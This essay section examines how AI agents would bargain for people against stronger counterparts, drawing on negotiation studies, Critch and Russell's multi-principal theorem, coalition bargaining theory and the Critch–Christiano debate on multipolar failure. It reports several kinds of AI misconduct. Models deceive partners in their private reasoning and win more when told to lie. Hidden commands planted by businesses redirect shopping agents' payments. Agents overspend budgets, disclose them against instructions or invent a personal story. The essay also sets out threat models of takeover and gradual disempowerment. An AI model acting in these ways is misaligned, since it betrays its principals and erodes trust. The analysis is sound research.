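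### When one side has the better model

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models haggle for imaginary buyers and sellers over electronic devices, vehicles and houses. The products and their retail prices were real. The buyer's agent had a budget, the seller's agent knew the estimated wholesale cost, and they had up to 30 rounds to agree. To measure what a weak agent loses, the researchers took the 39 negotiations that every pairing they were comparing had completed, and compared each pairing's average price with that of two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong model.

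| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Change in average price |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 14% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 8% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 7% lower |

Weak sellers lost much more than weak buyers, and the percentages understate the sellers' losses because their costs don't fall with the price. If something costs 80 to supply and normally sells for 100, a 14 percent lower price cuts the profit by 70 percent.

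Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had AI agents trade real people's belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each person then got an agent with $100 to spend, which haggled on the office messaging system without consulting that person. Anthropic ran four versions of this market at once. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. People carried out the deals from only one version, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

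Sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more for the same item than sellers represented by Haiku, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. The mean price was about $20, so having the weaker agent cost a person about 12 or 13 percent of that. One broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku.

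People with Haiku gave little sign of noticing. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Twenty-eight people had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, and they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them. Seventeen preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. That split could easily be due to chance, and people may not care much about a few dollars. But these participants could at least compare the two results, whereas humans judging a treaty wouldn't know what a better representative would have obtained.

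Anthropic found that telling agents to bargain hard had no significant effect on sales or prices, after allowing for the higher prices that aggressive sellers had asked for. The agents saw only each other's messages, so this fits Schelling's account of delegated bargaining, in which tough orders help only if the other side can see them. Anthropic notes some tension with another 2025 study, in which the way people prompted their agents affected the results.

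These trials are relevant to whether a representative could bargain effectively with more capable counterparts. They show that a less capable model gets worse deals even when both models come from the same company. The losses were probably limited because the participants had named minimum prices and an agent that received a poor offer could look for another buyer. A representative whose principals would die without a deal would not have these protections.

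### Knowing what the other side wants

A representative also has to use what it learns about its counterparts. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) tested this by telling language models what the other party valued in a negotiation over several issues. The models understood this information early and accurately, but didn't reliably get better deals with it. They often gave the other side something it wanted without securing something they valued in return, and the opening offers largely determined the final agreement. Requiring agents to name what they wanted for each concession made individual offers look more strategic but didn't make the agreements more efficient.

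Models can also misuse leverage. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) varied how good an alternative each side had if talks failed, and how much time pressure it was under. A negotiator with a good alternative and plenty of time doesn't need to concede as much, but the models tended to concede more when they were strong and less when they were weak. The researchers assigned the leverage, so the experiment doesn't test whether humans would have anything to offer. But it suggests that a representative could give too much away even from a strong position.

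### Alliances between people and models

O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, studied alliances in a simplified version of the board game Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories. Each has a secret goal of controlling two particular regions, and the first to reach their goal wins. Players can privately promise each other troops or peace, but nothing enforces these promises. Forty people played 82 games, each against three AI players drawn from six models. The researchers then had models play from the same starting positions as the humans.

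| | Humans | Pool of six models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Promises of troops per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Opponents negotiated with | 1.94 | 1.60 | 1.88 |

(The paper's introduction gives a lower figure, 73.5 percent, for how often humans closed a deal.)

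Humans made simpler deals than the models and hardly ever promised to send troops. They also negotiated with more opponents than the pool did and were more willing to attack the players they negotiated with. According to the paper's abstract, humans were significantly less reliable partners, but the difference between them and the pool could easily be due to chance. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro kept its agreements clearly more often than humans did. The models' private reasoning revealed deception in 20 percent of the pool's negotiations and 31 percent of Gemini's.

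In a larger set of games, models from the pool won 12.3 percent of the time when they could neither start negotiations nor receive offers, compared with 22.2 percent normally. This supports the general worry about exclusion, but the models showed no sign of shutting humans out, and humans won about as often as the best model. The game also doesn't test Yudkowsky's reason for expecting exclusion, because the models couldn't read each other's code and, like the humans, had only messages to rely on.

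The models played for themselves, so the game can't show how loyally they would serve a principal. When O'Neill and colleagues told models to deceive others where necessary, their win rate rose from 22.2 to 32.7 percent. This suggests that developers who rewarded a representative only for winning such games might teach it to lie, and counterparts would then have good reason not to trust it.

### Overspending, disclosure and bad advice

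An agent can also fail its principal without facing a better negotiator. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, distinguishes giving value to the other side from destroying it, for example by delaying a deal or accepting a contract that is worse than no contract.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, some agents accepted deals that were worse than no deal. Buyers' agents exceeded their budgets at rates from 0.4 percent for GPT-4o-mini to 11.8 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, and sellers' agents sold below cost at rates from 0.3 to 7.9 percent. OpenAI's o3 negotiated best overall, but it exceeded its budget 2.7 percent of the time, about seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini. Skill at bargaining is therefore poor evidence that a representative is aligned enough to stay within its mandate.

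Some buyers' agents revealed their budgets when asked, despite instructions not to unless necessary. Sellers then raised their demands to match, and some buyers paid more than the retail price. Humanity's representative would make a similar mistake if it told a counterpart the worst treaty humans would accept. Agents with large budgets also won smaller discounts, but Zhu, Sun and colleagues may overstate how much this reflects weak bargaining, because an agent whose budget is below the retail price needs a discount to buy within it.

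Manipulation also worked on some models in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market built at Microsoft in which some agents shopped for customers and others sold for restaurants and contractors. The researchers gave some businesses fake awards, invented reviews or hidden commands telling shopping agents to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but the hidden commands often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the manipulative business.

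Shopping agents also accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100 percent of the time and rarely chose the third, so the fastest seller had a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Customers tended to do worse when their agents had more options. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers got 44 percent less value with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) as their agent and 65 percent less with Claude Sonnet 4. A counterpart could exploit these habits by making the first proposal or by presenting the representative with many options.

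Agents made other mistakes because they knew too little about their principals. The interviews in *Project Deal* lasted less than ten minutes, and one agent bought its human a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. An agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog made up a story about moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects the agent was imitating a person chatting online.

### What these trials can't test

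None of these trials tests whether counterparts could verify a representative, because the agents could see each other's messages but not each other's weights or code. The experiments with open-source games described earlier come closer. The negotiation trials also don't test whether humans would have anything to offer, since the participants and imaginary principals started with money, goods or chips that others wanted.

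Commitment is also mostly untested. In the simulated markets, the software recorded each sale as final. In *Project Deal*, people exchanged goods with colleagues they would see again, and ordinary law backed their deals. Promises in *Cooperate to Compete* had no such backing, and players broke roughly a quarter to a third of them. That result measures how often players kept promises they were free to break, not whether an AI system could bind itself.

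The agents' similar training may also have made bargaining friendlier than it would be between systems with unrelated goals. In *Project Deal*, every agent was a Claude model, and one expressed delight at selling 19 ping-pong balls to "a fellow Claude" for $3. That is only one light-hearted exchange, but a representative with this attitude toward its counterpart might be too generous with its principals' property. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) points out that when a language model plays the other side, the results depend partly on which model it is. An agent that does well against an accommodating opponent might do badly against a ruthless one.

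These agents also had little to gain by betraying anyone. Bansal and colleagues note that customers in their market lost value through agents' mistakes, not through conflicting interests. A counterpart that could offer half a universe would test a representative's loyalty far more severely than a seller that claimed fake restaurant awards.

No negotiator in these trials was superintelligent, and some, such as GPT-3.5, were already old when the researchers tested them. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but superintelligent counterparts would presumably be better at exploiting the ones that remained. We also can't extrapolate from the 14 percent that GPT-3.5 lost to DeepSeek-R1. Against a superintelligence, a weaker representative might lose everything above the minimum its principals had set, or be persuaded to accept less than that minimum.

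## One representative or many

In most of those trials each agent served one person, but a representative of humanity would serve billions of people who disagree about what they want and what is likely to happen. States, companies and other groups might prefer to send their own representatives.

### One agent for principals who disagree

The economist John Harsanyi's standard method for serving several people at once is to maximise a fixed weighted sum of their utilities, as the merged system described earlier did. When the people share the same beliefs, every *Pareto-optimal* (efficient) policy maximises such a sum.

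In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) show that the recipe fails when beliefs differ. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake none of them has seen. Each person values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure that it is red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it is green.

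If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when the cake is green, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by her own beliefs, and Bob expects 27 by his. Both prefer this bet to an even split.

No fixed weights can produce the bet. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot always splits the cake. If it is higher, Alice always gets everything, and if it is lower, Bob does. (At exactly one third or two thirds two options tie, but no way of breaking the tie gives both of them 27.)

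Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal agent must at each point choose the action with the highest value of

*w*₁*P*₁*E*₁ + *w*₂*P*₂*E*₂.

Here *w*₁ is the first principal's starting weight, *P*₁ is the probability of everything the agent has since observed, according to this principal's beliefs, and *E*₁ is how well this principal would expect to do if the agent took the action. The other three terms are the same quantities for the second principal. The agent therefore judges each principal's prospects by that principal's own beliefs, and shifts weight towards whoever predicted events better. The same result holds for more than two principals.

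With equal starting weights, a red cake gives Alice 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Scaled to add up to 1, the new weights are 0.9 and 0.1.

| Division of a red cake | Alice gets | Bob gets | Score at equal weights | Score at 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | 30 | 0 | 15 | 27 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| All to Bob | 0 | 30 | 15 | 3 |

If the principals agree about everything the agent might observe, the weights never move, and Harsanyi's recipe returns as a special case.

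People who disagree can each expect to gain from sharing a single representative, which is an argument for having one. Critch and Russell have rival nations in mind. Suppose two countries would each expect a payoff of 22 from building their own AI system. They would refuse a joint system that offered them 20 each and accept one that offered 27. If they refuse to share a system, they may race to build their own, and each would then have less time to make its system safe.

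### Would the losers still think of it as theirs?

The example can also use a treaty instead of a cake. Half of humanity is 90 percent sure that the staple-maker will keep its word for ten years, and the other half is 90 percent sure that it won't. If it does, the doubters' weight falls from a half to a tenth. If the same happens with a second treaty, their weight falls to about 1.2 percent. A group that was certain something couldn't happen permanently loses all its weight if it happens.

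The doubters agreed to this because they expected to win. Critch and Russell note that such contracts help only if the principals remain willing to uphold them once the bets have settled. They leave to future work the case where principals keep some control over the agent, as humans with an off switch would. Half of humanity, with a tenth of the say, would have good reason to use that switch, and a counterpart could foresee this when deciding how far to trust the representative.

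The bet also probably wasn't a good idea. Alice and Bob each expected 27 because they disagreed about whether red or green was more likely, and they can't both be right. There is only one cake, and whoever loses gets nothing. Someone who thought red and green equally likely would expect the bet to give each of them 15, which is worse than the 20 they would get by sharing.

How badly the losers fare depends on what is at stake. If a whole cake were worth only 21, the robot would still split it at weights of 0.9 and 0.1, since 0.9 × 21 is less than 20. People who care far more about having enough than about having everything would therefore keep their share after one wrong prediction but lose it after two. A safer design would guarantee every group a minimum regardless of its predictions and use the weights to divide only the rest. The groups would give up some of the gains they expected from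 betting, but the losers would have much less reason to revolt.

### One seat or five

Separate representatives might also get humanity a larger share. Suppose a settlement needs every party's consent and gives each party an equal share. One representative of humanity bargaining with twenty superintelligences would get 1/21, or about 4.8 percent, while five would get 5/25 between them, or 20 percent.

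People can do worse by bargaining as a bloc than by bargaining alone, which economists call the Harsanyi paradox. One explanation is that a bloc trades its members' separate "rights to talk" for a single one. *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) takes up this explanation and changes the rules so that a bloc's chance of making the proposal grows with its size. In one example, two players who joined forces against a third each got 1.125 under the old rules, compared with 1.135 if they bargained alone. Under the new rules, they each get 1.167. By the paper's formula, five human groups that merged under the new rules would still get 5/25.

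But the superintelligences would have to accept those terms, and they could also increase their share by adding parties. If each of the twenty split itself into a hundred parties, the five humans would be 5 of 2,005 and get about a quarter of one percent. Extra seats help only if each occupant could block the deal. In the model in Sethi and Yoo's *Group bargaining*, where two groups divide a fixed surplus, a group's total share doesn't depend on its size.

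### When a counterpart can leave one out

Having many representatives becomes a weakness once a counterpart can do without one of them. Abreu and Manea (2023), in *Bargaining and Exclusion with Multiple Buyers*, study a seller who bargains with several buyers one at a time, and their results apply equally to a buyer facing several sellers. For example, the buyer could be the staple-maker, and the sellers could be five human groups that each control a power station worth 1 to it.

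| Who bargains for humans | Stations the staple-maker will take | Staple-maker gets | Humans get in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five representatives | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Five representatives | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| One representative | 4 | 2 | 2 |

If the staple-maker takes all five stations, it splits the value of each evenly with the owner. If it takes only four, every owner knows it can turn to someone else, and they compete until the humans get none of the value. (The model approaches these outcomes as everyone becomes more patient.) The staple-maker would therefore gain by committing to leave one group out, even if it could use all five stations. Abreu and Manea find that its best commitment is to exclude just one party without saying in advance which.

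A group that nobody can replace may have little to gain from a common representative. Suppose one group owns chip factories worth 10, two others own power stations worth 1 each, and the staple-maker will make only two deals. By the same formula, the chip-owners keep 5 and the others get nothing. If all three united, humans would get 5.5 in total, and the chip-owners could demand nearly all of the extra 0.5.

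The model also assumes that one group's deal doesn't affect the others, which is optimistic here because a group might sell the staple-maker something to use against everybody else. In Taylor's symmetry argument, human groups can keep up by copying the AI separately, but a counterpart could still set them against one another during bargaining.

Whether parties gain by uniting therefore depends on the rules. Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, find that forming a coalition is unprofitable when everybody has to agree but can be profitable otherwise. Segal (2003), in *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining*, gives a more general condition for games solved by the Shapley value and its relatives. Merging benefits two parties when the presence of others makes them less necessary to each other, and hurts them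 when it makes them more necessary. So merging hurts two groups that must both agree to a deal, because it leaves them with one veto instead of two.

People don't follow this theory closely. In *Decentralized or Collective Bargaining in a Strategy Experiment*, two players could face a third separately or jointly. Only one of the two had an interest in joining forces, yet they often did. Joining forces made no significant difference to what the two earned, but the third player earned less. Blocs may also bargain too hard. In the model of *The Politics of Bargaining as a Group* (2023), every member of a divided group favours more aggressive offers than they would make alone, because a bold offer tests the other side's resolve and so helps settle the group's internal disagreement. These offers also make talks more likely to fail, which could be very harmful if the representative is bargaining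 for all of humanity.

### Can loyal representatives produce a result nobody wants?

In the power station example, the humans can end up with nothing even if each of the five representatives is perfectly loyal. Critch and Christiano debated in 2021 whether something similar could happen to a whole economy.

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes a hypothetical "production web". Companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, too fast for regulators to follow. Goods are cheap and plentiful, and board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as arable land, drinking water and oxygen.

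Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that adapt instead of being bypassed, and it ends the same way each time. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, where the rest carry on if one walker gets distracted, and it hardly matters who is in front. On this view, aligning or shutting down one particular system won't stop the process, and someone also has to reduce the competitive pressure that drives it.

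Christiano objects that the systems in the story are plainly misaligned. An AI that served its company's shareholders could produce and invest as fast as its rivals and still hand over the profits when asked. It would warn the board about what was coming, and if oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure oxygen as other systems worked to build factories.

Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. In his version, the AI running a company starts out consulting its board regularly. The board finds that this makes the company sluggish and tells the AI to consult it less. The AI may warn that its decisions will suit the board less well, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but the boards never manage to agree to stop. Critch adds that a number very close to 1 isn't 1, and that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero.

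Christiano considers a system clearly misaligned if it keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board wants. Another participant thought that the great powers would step in, because they are few, they can coerce companies, and loyal AI advisers would warn their leaders that they were about to die. Critch still put the chance that two or more cultures would race each other into extinction this century at 10 percent or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3 percent at most.

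Christiano agreed that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining, and Critch agreed that alignment matters. They differed mainly over how much effort it takes to keep a system aligned while it competes. If a small team can check the system in a couple of days, a board that skips the check has made a bad bargain with its rivals. If checking takes a large part of the effort of training it, then alignment itself is the hard part.

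I find Christiano more convincing about the last stage of the story, in which capable and loyal systems watch their owners suffocate. Critch's case is stronger at the start, when people who distrust each other decide how much control to give up. Several representatives of humanity would be in the same position. They could see that the staple-maker was playing them off against each other and agree to hold out together, perhaps by reading one another's code. But their governments would have to let them promise this before the staple-maker made its offers.

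*Gradual Disempowerment* is closer to Critch's position. One proposed response is to give every person an AI representative. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that a corporation's AI systems can share information and strategy seamlessly, while millions of personal ones with different goals may struggle to act together. Eight billion representatives would have the same problem as the five power stations, on a much larger scale.

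### The same flaw in every representative

Several representatives may be safer than one, but only if they are different enough that one can fail without the others. Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, warns in *scaling sameness* that one adversarial prompt or unfamiliar situation can make every agent of the same kind fail at once. The failure can also look like success, because the agents check each other's work and confidently agree.

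Suppose each design has a 10 percent chance of a hidden flaw that makes a representative betray its principals.

| | At least one of five betrays | All five betray |
|---|---|---|
| One shared design | 10% | 10% |
| Five independent designs | 41% | 0.001% |

Independent designs are much better if one honest representative is enough to raise the alarm, but a shared design is better if one traitor is enough to ruin everyone, for example by selling the staple-maker a weapon. Real designs would fall between the two, since developers learn from the same research and much of the same data. A counterpart looking for a flaw to exploit would also gain more from finding one that all five representatives shared.

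### Who controls a single representative?

A single representative strong enough to bargain with superintelligences could also rule the people it represents, or help someone else rule them. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers aligned AI powerful enough to dominate all of humanity. Such a system pursues its principals' goals even if those goals are thoughtless or malicious, and the paper finds it plausible that "no human can be trusted with that amount of power".

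Spreading power among several people doesn't remove the danger. The paper adds that if several people have such a system, any one of them could try to subjugate the rest. If there were five representatives, the others could resist, provided that none was far ahead. If there were only one, no rival could resist whoever was able to rewrite its instructions. The off switch that protects humans from their representative would then be the main target for anyone trying to seize power.

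### Choosing a mandate

Somebody would still have to decide what goals a common representative should pursue. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) points out that humanity's interests are "neither well defined nor internally consistent", and that promoting the interests of one part of society often harms others.

Critch and Russell's theorem doesn't settle this, because it leaves the starting weights open. Weighting countries by population would be the obvious democratic choice. But a country able to build its own representative has a better disagreement point than one that can't, and it will stay out unless the common mandate offers it at least what it could get on its own. The weights that powerful countries would accept might therefore make something close to the present distribution of power permanent.

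Christiano's "preferences on reflection" would avoid taking today's quarrels as final, but people might reflect and still disagree.

Humans could instead leave the terms to the representative and vote on the result. In Sethi and Yoo's model, a group gets a larger share if it needs a larger supermajority to ratify a deal, and its members divide that share more equally. As with Schelling's board of directors, the constraint strengthens the group's bargaining position but may prevent a deal. A larger supermajority also means that a hostile counterpart that wants the treaty to fail needs to bribe fewer voters. With five groups voting, it needs to bribe only one if the vote must be unanimous, and two if four votes are enough.

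It may work best for a common representative to bargain only over what no group would willingly trade away, such as human survival and a guaranteed minimum of land and energy, while separate representatives handle everything else. A counterpart then couldn't offer to spare some groups but not others, and the common representative would have less power to abuse. The groups would have to agree on which issues the common representative would handle. They would also have to stop a counterpart from reopening the common terms by offering one group so much in a side deal that it no longer cared what happened to the rest.
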